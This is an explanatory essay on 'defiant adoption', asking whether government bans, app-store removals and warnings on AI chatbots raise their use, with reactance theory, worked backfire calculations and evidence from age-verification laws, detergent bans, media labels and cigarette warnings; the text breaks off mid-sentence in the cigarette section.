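# Defiant adoption: do bans and warnings raise the use of AI tools?

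## What defiant adoption means and how it can be measured

Defiant adoption means starting to use a product, or using it more, because someone has restricted it or warned against it. Long before computers, people suspected that banning something draws attention to it. Defiant adoption matters for AI systems because governments, employers and AI companies now set many access limits (rules or technical barriers that decide who may use a system, or for what), often for safety. A limit that drew in more users than it kept out would defeat its purpose. The questions are whether defiant adoption happens with AI, how large the effect is, and when it outweighs the use that a restriction prevents.

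A rise in downloads after a ban does not prove that the ban caused it. On Friday 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered the US federal government to stop using the products of Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, but the order did not restrict the public's access. Gold's *Anthropic's Claude is suddenly the most popular iPhone app following Pentagon feud* reports that Claude rose from around 42nd among free iPhone apps early that month to first by Saturday. But it was already sixth on Wednesday and fourth on Thursday, according to figures published by Digital Today. Anthropic had also taken a jab at its rival OpenAI during the Super Bowl a few weeks earlier. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after the order, and some social media users called for dumping ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. Any of these could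 have moved the ranking.

### Defiance and its look-alikes

Adoption is defiant only if a ban or warning caused it, so a woman who installs a chatbot in the week of a ban counts as a defiant adopter only if she would not have installed it otherwise. Her motive can vary. She may want to regain a freedom she feels she is losing, which psychologists call reactance, or she may have first heard of the product through news of the ban, which is an attention effect.

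Circumvention means evading a restriction to keep using a product or to start using it. Existing users who evade a block are continuing their earlier use, so they don't raise total use. Displacement is a switch from the restricted product to a substitute. It raises use of the substitute, but not necessarily because of defiance. A new product may also have been growing already, so its use would have risen that month even without a ban.

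The best available measurement of the first two comes from outside AI. Since 2023, 25 US states have passed laws requiring pornography websites to check users' ages, and the largest site, Pornhub, responded in most of them by shutting out everyone. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed the browsing of a changing panel of about 550,000 US internet users. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 adult sites beforehand, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access, so those hours simply carried on. Another 30 continued on the restricted sites through circumvention, 10 moved to unrestricted sites, and 10 stopped. Ninety hours out of 100 survived, then, and not one of them need have been defiant. (Some could have been. The 30 hours are a net figure, and a little new use might hide among the old.)

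Defiant adoption also has to be kept apart from backfire, the case in which total use after a restriction is higher than it would have been without one. Economists have a useful vocabulary for this. Kowalski's *Counting Defiers* (2019) sorts the people in an experiment into four types: those who take up a treatment whatever happens, those who never do, "compliers" whose take-up follows the intervention, and "defiers" whose take-up runs against it. Apply that to a ban on a chatbot in a town of 1,000 adults, with invented numbers. Say 200 people use it with or without the ban, 715 never use it, 60 use it only if there is no ban, and 25 use it only if there is one. Without the ban the chatbot has 260 users. With it, there are 225. The change in the number of users is the number of defiers minus the number of compliers:

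$$25 - 60 = -35$$

So 25 people adopted in defiance, but the ban still reduced use overall. A ban backfires only if defiers outnumber compliers or use the product so heavily that total hours of use rise anyway. Similarly, Kowalski's statistical test can reject the hypothesis of zero defiers in an experiment where compliers appear to be in the majority.

The usage record doesn't show which of the 225 users under the ban are the 25 defiers and which are the 200 who would have used the chatbot anyway. A later paper under the same title, *Counting Defiers* (2024), shows what assumption is needed to label individuals. In its example, 50 of the 61 people assigned to an intervention took up the treatment. The 11 who declined are certain to be defiers only if we assume that nobody in the sample would have declined regardless. For a ban, the equivalent assumption is that nobody would use the chatbot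 whether or not it was banned, which can't plausibly hold for any popular product. Claims about defiant adoption of AI therefore rest on comparisons between groups, or on people's own accounts of why they signed up.

### Kinds of restriction

Restrictions on AI systems differ, for this purpose, mainly in whether ordinary people lose access. The evidence covers seven kinds.

- An official warning takes nothing away. In February 2025 South Korea's data protection agency "strongly advised" people who already had the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to use it with caution, as Fortune (2025) reported, and left them free to carry on.
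- Removal from an app store stops new downloads but does not by itself take the product from those who have it. DeepSeek's apps left the Korean stores that same weekend, and PBS noted that neither existing users nor people on personal computers were affected. Apple went further in November 2026 with Talkie AI, a chatbot app with 11 million monthly users, which it pulled worldwide, according to Sorace (2026), in *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*.
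- A nationwide network block does cut off the public, apart from people who evade it. Italy's ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 lasted nearly a month, and Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines shut out Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, for several weeks. Both cases appear in Surfshark's *DeepSeek is the most frequently restricted chatbot worldwide* (2026), a survey by a company that sells evasion tools and so has an interest in the subject.
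- Bans on government or company devices bind employees and leave everyone else alone. Most restrictions on DeepSeek are of this sort: Surfshark found at least nine countries with some restriction, of which only Italy and South Korea had gone nationwide. Many South Korean companies had also blocked it on their own networks, according to The Express Tribune's *South Korea halts new downloads of DeepSeek over privacy concerns*.
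- Providers exclude whole countries. At least 40 countries and territories are missing from OpenAI's list of places where it offers ChatGPT, Surfshark found. The public there has no official access, but where it never had any, there is no "before" with which to compare.
- Forced withdrawal of a model takes it from everybody at once. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both for all customers in order to comply. Fable 5 was back by 1 July, as Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported. A Chinese rule of July 2026 had a similar effect on companion chatbots, which ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all pulled, according to Stanciuc (2026),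 in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*. No government can do this to an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run.
- Release to vetted users only means that the public never receives the restricted version. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page offers that model to approved security and life-science organisations. Everyone else can have Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky uses.

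These differences affect whether a measure can raise overall use. A warning, or a ban that applies only to civil servants' laptops, prevents little use among the general public, so a modest number of curious new users could outweigh the loss. A complete withdrawal prevents much more use, and people who resent it can hardly adopt a tool that is no longer available, though they can turn to a substitute. Surfshark's count of 14 government bans in 13 countries combines measures that differ widely in how likely they are to provoke people.

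### What studies measure

Researchers rarely observe adoption directly. Instead, they measure searches, downloads, active users, amount of use (such as minutes or messages), purchases of evasion tools, and stated desire, which is how much people tell an interviewer or experimenter they want the product. These six measures can move separately, and even in opposite directions, so they should not be treated as measures of the same thing.

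Search data are the easiest to get. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, studied the same age-verification laws as Brown and colleagues, using Google Trends, which reports how popular a search term is relative to all searches. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main restricted site were down 51%, searches for a large unrestricted competitor were up 48.1%, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), a common kind of evasion tool, were up 23.6%. Brown and colleagues measured time spent and found a smaller shift. The unrestricted sites in their top 25 gained about half a minute per device per week on a base of 2.3 minutes, roughly a fifth, and total time on adult sites fell. The two increases in searches, read alone, could therefore make the laws look ineffective or even counterproductive. The two studies cover different sets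 of sites, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but Brown and colleagues note that search data of this kind are generally better at showing the direction of a change than its size. Such data also miss activity that runs through VPNs.

A search for an evasion tool is even weaker evidence of defiant adoption. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that on the first working day after Italy banned ChatGPT, the VPN share of Italian searches was 52 percentage points higher than their model predicted, on Google's relative scale. The gap averaged about 21 points over the week. They warned that searches might reveal only "stated" preferences, so they also examined use of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. The number of ordinary Tor users hardly changed, while a less common type of connection gained roughly a tenth. Even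 buying a VPN shows only that someone was ready to evade something. The buyer may have used ChatGPT every day for months before the ban, and plenty of people buy VPNs for unrelated reasons.

Downloads count people who tried an app, and most of them soon stop using it. According to the app-analytics firm Sensor Tower, cited in Ammon News' *Meta's Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026), an average of 19% of US users of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were still using the apps seven days after downloading them, and 16% after fourteen. At that rate, a ban that prompted 100,000 extra downloads would leave about 16,000 extra users two weeks later, assuming that people who download an app in defiance keep using it as often as others do, which they may well not. Chart position is a worse measure than downloads, because an app can climb when its competitors' downloads fall.

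The number of users and the amount of use can also change by very different proportions, because use is usually very unequal. Among the devices in Brown and colleagues' panel that visited adult sites, the heaviest third averaged 36.8 minutes a week and the lightest third 0.13. A restriction that drove off the entire lightest third would cut the number of users by a third but the time spent by less than 1%. If chatbot use is similarly unequal, a ban could halve the number of users and barely reduce total use. Stated desire is the measure furthest from use, because people can say they want a forbidden thing without spending the money, making the effort or breaking the rule that getting it may require.

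### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Any claim about the effect of a ban compares actual use with a counterfactual, the use that would have occurred without the ban. Researchers cannot observe the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it. The most reliable way is to assign the restriction at random, which is possible in laboratory experiments but which governments almost never do. The next best is a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researchers' control restricts one group but not a similar one. Italy's sudden ban was a natural experiment because Kreitmeir and Raschky could compare Italian programmers with programmers in Austria and France, where ChatGPT stayed available.

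The standard calculation is called difference in differences. Suppose country A bans a chatbot and its neighbour B does not, and suppose these are the weekly users per 1,000 adults:

| | Month before | Month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (ban) | 100 | 115 | +15 |
| Country B (no ban) | 80 | 100 | +20 |

A newspaper in country A would report that use rose 15% after the ban. But use in B rose by 20 users per 1,000 with no ban at all. If A would have grown by the same amount, it would have reached 120, and the estimated effect of the ban is

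$$(115 - 100) - (100 - 80) = -5$$

The ban lowered use while use was rising. For a backfire, A would have had to finish above 120.

The estimate assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the ban, and it can depend on whether "parallel" means growth by the same number or the same percentage. B grew by 25%. If A would have grown by the same percentage, it would have reached 125, and the ban's estimated effect would double to −10. Researchers cannot test the assumption for the period after the ban, but they can check whether the groups moved together before it. Brown and colleagues did so for the 16 weeks before each shutdown and found differences close to zero. Where no single neighbour resembles the affected place, researchers can use a synthetic control, which is a blend of unaffected places built to track the affected place's past. Lang and colleagues built theirs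 from states without age-verification laws.

Some people in a restricted group evade the restriction, which dilutes estimates of its effect. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers during Italy's ChatGPT ban, explains that if 40% of the affected developers keep their access, the average effect over the whole group is only 60% of the effect on those who lost it. An estimate of how losing ChatGPT changes a programmer's output should correct for this, but an estimate of how a ban changes total use should not, because the evaders' use is part of the total.

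The other is harder to deal with. Difference in differences assumes that what happens in A doesn't affect B, but people in B can read about A's ban. Suppose that 4 of B's 20 new users per 1,000 signed up because they had read about it. Without any ban, B would have grown by 16 and A would have reached 116, so the true effect of the ban in A is −1 rather than −5. The standard calculation would also count B's 4 defiant adopters per 1,000 as ordinary growth, because B banned nothing. The more widely a ban is reported, the more this comparison will understate defiance. The federal order against Anthropic made headlines everywhere within hours, so it is hard to identify an unaffected group.

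## Theories of why a ban could raise or lower use

A ban could lead people to take up a chatbot for several different reasons. Each reason would bring in different people at different times, so the pattern of new use can help researchers tell which reason, if any, applied.

### Reactance

The best-known explanation of why a ban could raise use is reactance. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966 and restated it with Sharon Brehm in 1981. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research since then and divides the process into four steps: a person has a freedom, something threatens or eliminates it, reactance arises, and the person tries to restore the freedom.

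In Brehm's theory, a person has a freedom only if she knows that the behaviour exists and feels capable of it, though she need not have tried it. A teacher who has been meaning to try a chatbot can feel reactance when her government bans it, but someone who first hears of the chatbot through the ban had no such freedom to lose. Reactance should also depend on how important the freedom is. Brehm held that people react more strongly when nothing else would meet the same need. If so, a ban on one of several similar chatbots should provoke much less reactance than a ban on all of them, though Rosenberg and colleagues note that researchers have barely studied this part of the theory. There is better evidence that the size of the threat matters, since experiments have found more reactance to severe threats than to mild ones.

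The main effects of reactance are that people may do the forbidden thing, which psychologists call a boomerang effect, or want it more. They can also vent reactance by encouraging friends to defy the rule or by insulting whoever made it. People could therefore be furious about a chatbot ban and still use the chatbot less.

Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, use the links people form between behaviours and goals to explain why a prohibition might make something more attractive. On their account, a behaviour that harms one goal, such as staying out of trouble, comes to look like an especially good way of achieving another, such as independence. A warning that stresses the harm could then put off casual users but make the product more appealing to devoted ones. One remedy their account suggests is to offer a substitute that serves the same goal.

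For decades the theory risked being circular. Researchers did not measure reactance directly but inferred it from people doing or wanting the forbidden thing, which was the behaviour it was supposed to explain. In 2005 Dillard and Shen proposed measuring it directly, as a blend of anger and negative thoughts such as arguments against the message. Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, tested the theory's two-step sequence, in which people perceive a threat to their freedom and reactance follows, in an online experiment with 955 people. The sequence fitted the data better than the alternatives did, but the experiment involved interpersonal advice, not a ban. Researchers still disagree about how the anger and the negative thoughts interact, and LMU Munich's *The Psychological Reactance Process Model* separates the emotional process from the cognitive one. Even so, a direct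 measure makes the theory easier to refute. If people who signed up for a chatbot after a ban were no angrier about the ban, and no readier to argue with the reasons for it, than people who stayed away, reactance would be a poor explanation for the sign-ups.

Reactance should also depend on whether resistance looks worthwhile. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, found that people valued a freedom less when they were certain to lose it, but more when the restriction might not happen. Laurin's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They’re Stuck With*, is that stronger desire is useful only if it motivates a fight that one might win. Schumpe and Leander cite a related theory that reactance is weakest when defiance is either very easy or impossible. By this reasoning, an imperfectly enforced or legally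 doubtful ban on a chatbot should arouse more desire for it than a ban that is impossible to evade. Evidence that permanent, inescapable withdrawals arouse the most desire would count against the theory.

### Attention and inference

News of a ban can also raise use among people who feel no anger about it, by drawing their attention to the tool (the attention effect). The clearest evidence that bad publicity can do this comes from book reviews. In *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity*, Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen (2010) tracked weekly US sales of 244 hardcover fiction titles reviewed in *The New York Times* and measured how sales changed just after each review. A negative review raised sales by 45% for authors with one earlier book or none, about as much as a positive review did, but cut sales by about 15% for authors with ten or more earlier books.

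Berger and colleagues explain the difference by separating evaluation from awareness. A bad review lowers readers' opinion of a book, but it also lets more people know about it. Most people who might buy a Stephen King novel already know about it, so a bad review can only put them off. Hardly anyone has heard of a newcomer's book, so even a bad review can bring in buyers. Some readers may also remember the title later and forget that the reviewer disliked it. Unlike a ban, a bad review leaves the book on sale, so there is no reason to expect a ban to produce increases of this size.

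The lawsuit behind the term "Streisand effect" also concerned something obscure. Before Barbra Streisand sued over an online photograph of her house, it had only six downloads, two of them by her own lawyers. It had 420,000 in the month after the press noticed the lawsuit, according to HowStuffWorks. Jansen and Martin's *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* lists five tactics that censors use to limit outrage, including hiding the censorship. Hiding a ban would also prevent an attention effect, but a government can hardly hide a ban that it expects millions of people to obey.

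If a ban raises use by drawing attention to the product, the new users should be mainly people who had not heard of it or had forgotten it. Their numbers should depend more on the amount of news coverage than on the severity of the ban, and they should also appear in places where no ban applies. A rise confined to people who already knew the product well would be evidence against this explanation.

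News of a ban may also change what people believe about the product, since governments seldom restrict useless things. How much people should change their beliefs depends on how selective the government is. In an invented example, one AI tool in ten is unusually powerful, and the government restricts 30% of powerful tools but only 3% of ordinary ones. Out of 1,000 tools, it would restrict 30 powerful and 27 ordinary ones. Someone who knew nothing else about a restricted tool should then raise their estimate of the chance that it is powerful from 10% to 53%. If the government restricted 30% of both kinds, the estimate should stay at 10%. *Exploring the Streisand Effect*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that each restriction by a habitual censor is a weaker signal, though the censor's secrecy may make people curious in general.

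The stated reason for a restriction should matter too, because it affects what people infer about the tool. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June 2026, people could reasonably infer that the model was capable. South Korea removed DeepSeek from app stores over privacy, which gave people more reason to infer that using it would put their data at risk.

Hagenbach and Koessler (2017), in *The Streisand effect*, model censorship as a game. A star knows whether a photograph of her is embarrassing or neutral, and decides whether to censor it. The public sees only her decision, and searches harder the more embarrassing it expects the picture to be. Censorship makes the picture harder to find but gives people a reason to look. If everyone is fully rational, no star censors a picture that people would be unlikely to find if they believed it was neutral, because leaving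 it alone hides it better. In this game, censorship increases the picture's exposure only if the star doesn't fully understand what her decision reveals. A regulator who understood what a ban would reveal, and who cared only about limiting use, would often leave an obscure AI tool alone.

To test the inference, researchers could ask people before and after a ban how capable they think the tool is. If sign-ups rose but those ratings did not, something else must have brought in the new users.

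### Protest and the rush before a ban

Some people may adopt a product to protest against whoever restricted it, or to support the company that makes it, even if they lost nothing themselves. The February 2026 order against Anthropic left the public free to use Claude, so anger at losing access cannot explain the downloads that followed, but solidarity might explain some of them. Protest is hard to separate from reactance, because people can also feel reactance on behalf of others. Rosenberg and colleagues report that this second-hand reactance produces a slower bodily response than a direct threat does.

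There is little direct evidence that people adopt AI tools in protest. The nearest support comes from research on corporate crime. *Defiance Theory and Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending* (Bouffard and Piquero, 2010) summarises a 1996 study in which Paternoster and Simpson examined people's intentions to commit such crimes. They found that people counted the chance to challenge an unfair law as a benefit of breaking it, but committing a corporate crime is very different from installing an app. If protest is the motive, new users should lean towards one political side and make their choice public, and many should stop using the app soon after installing it, because installing it was enough to make their point. People who told nobody and still used the chatbot every day three months later are unlikely to be protesters.

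Demand can also rise before a ban takes effect. Reactance may be part of the reason, since Schumpe and Leander describe it as stronger just before a restriction than after. A Technical University of Munich article (Becker, 2025) describes seven studies of resistance to rules such as workplace smoking bans and seat-belt laws. The researchers started from the observation that reactance often seemed to decline once a rule was in place.

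A simpler reason a ban could raise use is that people who expect it may download the tool early. Anyone who expected DeepSeek's removal from the South Korean app stores had a motive to do this, since installed copies kept working. The motive is even stronger for an open-weight model, because a copy on a hard disk outlasts any ban, but much weaker for an online service that a government is about to block. This kind of rush should appear between the announcement of a ban and its start. A dip should follow if people were only downloading sooner what they would have downloaded anyway. Bans imposed without notice leave no time for a rush.

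People may rush to use an AI tool just before a ban takes effect. This anticipatory demand inflates use in the month before the ban, so comparing that month with the month after makes the ban look more effective than it was.

### Defiance after punishment

Criminologists have asked a narrower question about when punishment makes the punished person offend more. Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, argued that a sanction can reduce offending, increase it or make no difference, depending on the offender, the offence and the setting. He defined "defiance" as a net increase in offending caused by a "proud, shameless reaction" to the sanction. Bouffard and Piquero list four necessary conditions for defiance: the offender thinks the sanction unfair, feels stigmatised by it, refuses to acknowledge the shame of it, and has weak ties to society. An unfair sanction should still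 deter an offender with strong ties if he accepts the shame, and should have no effect on him if he doesn't.

Bouffard and Piquero tested this on 212 men from a group born in Philadelphia in 1945, all of whom had come into contact with the police at least once. Among those who thought the police had treated them fairly the first time, 52% had further contact. The figure was 79% among men who thought their treatment unfair or stigmatising and had weak social ties but accepted the shame. It was 67% among men who met all four of the theory's conditions, although the theory predicts the highest figure for them. Unfairness and weak ties seem to matter more than shame, but only 12 men met all four conditions, and the measures were crude. A high-school diploma stood in for social ties, and a man counted as denying shame if he said he had feared nothing after the encounter.

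Sherman's theory fits an employee whose firm has disciplined her for using a chatbot better than it fits the public under a national ban, most of whom have not been punished. It is also mainly about people who already break the rule, so it could explain heavier use by existing users more easily than the arrival of new ones. Braithwaite (2018) goes further than Sherman, arguing that defiance effects exceed deterrence under most conditions. If that held for AI bans, penalties for individual users would usually increase use. But Braithwaite's subject is crime, and a worker who risks her job over a chatbot may have far stronger social ties than the offenders he has in mind.

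### What holds use down

The most dependable effect of a ban is probably that it makes AI tools harder to use. Some people will not spend the money or effort needed to get around the ban, and others do not know how. *Exploring the Streisand Effect* adds that blocking a website may increase interest for a while, but the small inconvenience of getting around the block remains after the news coverage fades.

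Fear of punishment deters people less than lawmakers tend to assume. Tyler's (2024) review of deterrence research concludes that deterrence works but its effects are typically weak, and that the likelihood of punishment matters most, its speed next and its severity least. He cites a 1993 finding by the drug policy researcher Robert MacCoun that the perceived risk of using drugs explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use. An employer who threatens to dismiss staff for using a chatbot, but cannot see what they do on their own phones, is threatening a severe punishment that is unlikely to happen.

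A warning can also work as intended, by persuading people that the product is dangerous or bad. This should matter most for products people already know, as with the established novelists whose sales fell after poor reviews. People also care what others think of them, so a student may give up a chatbot because her friends have come to see using it as cheating, whatever the school's penalty.

These forces operate at the same time as the ones that raise use. MacCoun (1993), in *Drugs and the Law*, identified at least seven mechanisms through which the law influences drug use, some of them counterproductive. MacCoun and Caulkins (1997), in *Examining the Behavioral Assumptions of the National Drug Control Strategy*, name the seven and criticise US drug policy for relying on a view of human nature that covers only three: availability, price and fear of legal sanctions. Applied to a ban on a chatbot,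 the seven might work like this:

| Mechanism | Likely effect on use |
|---|---|
| Availability | Lowers it, because access takes more effort |
| Price | Lowers it if evasion costs money |
| Fear of legal sanctions | Lowers it if detection is likely |
| Symbolic threshold (the line between legal and illegal) | Lowers it among people who obey the law on principle |
| Forbidden fruit | Raises it among people whom prohibition attracts |
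| Stigma | Lowers it through embarrassment, but may raise it among people who already carry the label of rule-breaker |
| Informal social control | Depends on whether friends and colleagues disapprove of the chatbot or of the ban |

### When recruits outnumber the people stopped

A simple model shows what it would take for the forces that raise use to win. Let *p* be the share of people who would use the tool without the restriction, *d* the share of those users whom the restriction stops, and *r* the share of everyone else whom it recruits. With the restriction in place, the share of people using the tool is

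$$p(1-d) + (1-p)\,r$$

This exceeds *p* only if the recruits, $(1-p)\,r$, outnumber the people stopped, $dp$. Dividing both by $1-p$ gives the condition for a backfire:

$$r > \frac{d\,p}{1-p}$$

Take a restriction that stops half of all users. If 1% of people would otherwise have used the tool, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.01 / 0.99, so recruiting about 0.5% of non-users is enough. If 40% would have used it, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.6, and the restriction would have to recruit a third of all non-users. Here is the share of non-users it must recruit for other values:

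| Would use it without the restriction | Restriction stops 10% of users | Stops 50% | Stops 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 5.6% | 10% |
| 40% | 6.7% | 33% | 60% |
| 70% | 23% | Impossible | Impossible |

In the bottom row, too few non-users are left to make up for the losses. In the invented town described earlier, the ban led 60 of the 260 users, or 23%, to stop. The number of users would have risen only if the ban had also led more than 8.1% of the 740 non-users to start, and it led 3.4% to do so.

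An obscure product has a low threshold because it has few users to lose and many people left to recruit. It also has more to gain from publicity. Suppose 1% of people would use an obscure tool without a ban, and 5% of the rest have heard of it. News of a ban reaches 30% of the non-users who hadn't heard of the tool, and 2% of those it reaches try it. Of the non-users who already knew of it, 1% adopt it in defiance. The ban then recruits about 0.6% of non-users, just over the 0.5% needed for it to backfire. If 40% of people would use a famous tool and 98% of the rest have heard of it, the same rates recruit about 1% of non-users, nearly all through defiance, but the ban would have to recruit 33% to backfire.

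Most bans on obscure products get no publicity, so it does not follow that most of them backfire. *Exploring the Streisand Effect* suggests that cases large enough to reach the general news are probably very rare, and notes that hardly any of the vast number of takedown requests sent to Google attract attention. But news can travel within a small community. When a diving company in the Maldives sued the owners of a scuba forum over criticism of its equipment, the national press ignored the case, but divers talked about it a great deal. The relevant population for an AI tool may be equally small. A restricted model for designing proteins could be unknown to the public but already familiar to most of the biologists who might use it, so *p* should be measured among the people whose use the restriction is meant to limit.

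The model counts users but leaves out how much they use the tool and what they do with it. MacCoun and Martin (2008), in *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime*, criticise drug policy for a similar focus on the number of users. To calculate a drug's total harm, they multiply the number of users by the quantity each consumes and the average harm per dose, and note that the heaviest users account for a disproportionate share of it. Accounting for quantity changes the backfire condition. If the people stopped by a ban had each used a chatbot for ten minutes a week and each recruit uses it for two, the ban must recruit five times as many people before total use rises, or about 2.5% of non-users in the 1% case instead of 0.5%. If the ban stops only light users while heavy users evade it, the threshold falls. Accounting for harm could change the answer again, since one recruit who wants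 a dangerous capability may do more harm than a thousand who want help with homework.

The model also describes a single moment. Recruits may lose interest within weeks while the restriction keeps stopping people, so a ban that raises use in its first week can lower it over a year. The model ignores displacement and adoption in places without the restriction. *d* and *r* are also not independent, because a harsher ban will usually stop more people and attract more publicity and anger. Past some point, though, greater severity should stop increasing recruitment, since people cannot adopt an AI model that no longer runs anywhere.

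## Experiments on forbidden and labelled products

Psychologists investigated how many people restrictions attract to detergent, films and cigarettes long before any government banned a chatbot. Few of them studied an actual ban. Most tested labels, which advise people against a product but leave them free to use it, so their results apply more directly to warnings about AI tools than to bans.

### A ban on detergent

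On 1 January 1972, Dade County, Florida, which includes Miami, banned the sale, possession and use of laundry detergents containing phosphates to reduce water pollution. *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory* (Mazis, 1975) compared Miami with Tampa, where phosphates stayed legal. Seven to nine weeks after the ban began, interviewers asked 76 women in Miami and 45 in Tampa to rate the phosphate detergent they had used most in the previous six months. To keep the groups similar, Mazis chose only white, English-speaking, middle-income mothers living in single-family homes.

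The women rated their detergent out of 11 on seven qualities, such as whiteness and stain removal. The Miami women gave higher average scores on all seven. Their overall average was 8.6, compared with 8.0 in Tampa, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary). The Miami women were also less inclined to agree that government should play an important role in protecting water from pollution.

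Reactance theory predicts both results, but there is a duller explanation for the first, which Mazis raised himself. The Miami women had spent two months washing with phosphate-free detergent. If it cleaned less well, their old brand would have looked better by comparison. He therefore put more weight on a comparison within Miami. One manufacturer had quickly reformulated all its brands, so 23 of the women could go on buying a familiar name, while 44 had to change brands. Both groups had lost phosphates, but those who had to switch had lost more of their choice. These are their average scores:

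| | Phosphate-free detergent | Phosphate detergent |
|---|---|---|
| Had to change brand | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| Could keep their brand | 7.9 | 8.7 |

The women who had lost more choice thought less of the substitute, but they did not think more of the banned product. They were also more likely to believe that the new detergent cost more to use (71% against 30%). Mazis suggested that people who already liked their old detergent had little room to like it more, so their reactance lowered their opinion of the replacement instead. Ordinary brand loyalty could produce a similar pattern. If the result carries over to chatbots, a ban on one might put people off the permitted alternatives, and so reduce displacement, without making the banned one more attractive.

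Some Miami households defied the ban by smuggling detergent in from neighbouring counties, and others had stocked up before it began. Mazis made no predictions about either group, because they may have been the people who already liked phosphates best. His study is often a starting point for claims that bans increase demand, but its evidence is about opinions. He didn't measure how much phosphate detergent anyone used, and women who missed it may still have used far less of it.

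### Labels on films and video games

Bushman describes two rival theories of warning labels. A warning makes a product more attractive according to the "forbidden fruit" theory, and less attractive according to the "tainted fruit" theory.

In 1996 Bushman and Stack tested the theories on 360 American college students, who read one-paragraph descriptions of twelve invented television films. The researchers compared warnings about violence with labels that only gave information about it. Both help viewers who like violence find it, so any extra interest produced by the warnings must come from being warned. The warnings increased interest in the violent films, and the information labels did not have the same effect. Bushman found a forbidden-fruit effect again in 2006, with 900 people aged 9 to 77.

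In 2009, Nije Bijvank and colleagues found something similar for video games. They showed 310 Dutch children aged 7 to 17 descriptions of invented games with age and content labels. HealthDay reported that children of all ages were more eager to play games with restrictive age labels, and that labels indicating violence also attracted them, especially boys. Fox News reported that the violence labels appealed more to children who tended to do the opposite of what they were told, which fits reactance. But children could also prefer restricted games without being defiant, because an age label carries information. A child who knows only one paragraph about a game may reasonably guess that a game for over-16s will be more exciting than one for all ages.

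The average effect in this research is small. Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, summarise a 2003 meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier studies) by Bushman and Cantor. The standardised effect averaged 0.21 among children and adolescents. It was 0.25 for males and 0.003, practically zero, for females. Labels put off children under 8, attracted people aged 8 to about 22, and put off anyone older. The Dutch finding that age labels attracted even seven-year-olds of both sexes does not fit this pattern well.

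Gosselt and colleagues suspected that the design of earlier experiments was producing the effect. Researchers had typically described a product in a sentence or a paragraph and made its label hard to miss. Bushman and Stack, for example, printed their warnings in capital letters between asterisks. A real film or game box has pictures and a blurb, and its age label is a small symbol in a corner.

So they ran the test again with real covers. They showed 657 Dutch pupils, aged 9 to 11 or 13 to 15, the covers of ten little-known DVDs or games on a laptop. On six of the covers, they varied the age symbol and added or left out symbols for violence, sex and bad language. The pupils scored each product's appeal out of 10. The average was 6.00 for products without an age symbol, 6.02 for those the pupil was old enough for, and 6.01 for those the pupil was too young for. The sample was large enough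 that it would almost certainly have revealed an effect of the size in the meta-analysis. The symbols made no difference even among the 270 pupils who scored high on both rebelliousness and thrill-seeking.

The content symbols, if anything, put pupils off. Among the younger group, products with the symbols averaged 6.12 and products without them 6.45. This difference makes it unlikely that the children had overlooked the labels. Christenson had found a similar tainted-fruit effect in 1992, when he put "explicit lyrics" stickers on real album covers. The forbidden-fruit effect has replicated several times with sparse descriptions and prominent labels, but neither of these tests with realistic packaging found it. All of these experiments measured how much people said they wanted something. In the studies with invented titles, participants could not have gone on to watch or play what they had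 rated, because it did not exist.

The difference in packaging may matter for AI. People who have used ChatGPT for years know far more about it than a warning could tell them, so a warning about it is like a small symbol on a detailed cover. A model that the public has heard of only because a government restricted it is more like one of Bushman and Stack's invented films.

### Warnings on cigarettes

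Research on cigarette warnings comes closer to measuring use. Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, ran a randomised trial with 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina. The smokers brought in their own cigarettes every week for four weeks, and staff stuck labels on the packs. About half the smokers had pictures of the harms of smoking put on the top half of the front and back of their packs, and the rest had one of the existing text warnings put on the side.

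During the trial, 40% of the smokers given picture warnings tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% of those given text warnings. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for a week. The participants were volunteers who reported their own smoking and knew the study was about labels, which may have encouraged some to report quitting. Still, the smokers given picture warnings reported more quitting, whereas a backfire would have meant less.

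The pictures also provoked reactance. Hall, Sheeran and colleagues (2017), in *Negative affect, message reactance and perceived risk*, used the same trial to work out how much damage it did. They asked smokers whether the warning annoyed them, whether it was trying to manipulate them, and whether it exaggerated. They then estimated two links in a chain, in units of standard deviations. The pictures raised reactance by 0.25, and each unit of reactance went with a fall of 0.17 in intentions to quit. Multiplying the two gives the effect that passed through reactance:

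$$0.25 \times (-0.17) \approx -0.04$$

The same calculation for fear, disgust and other unpleasant feelings gives

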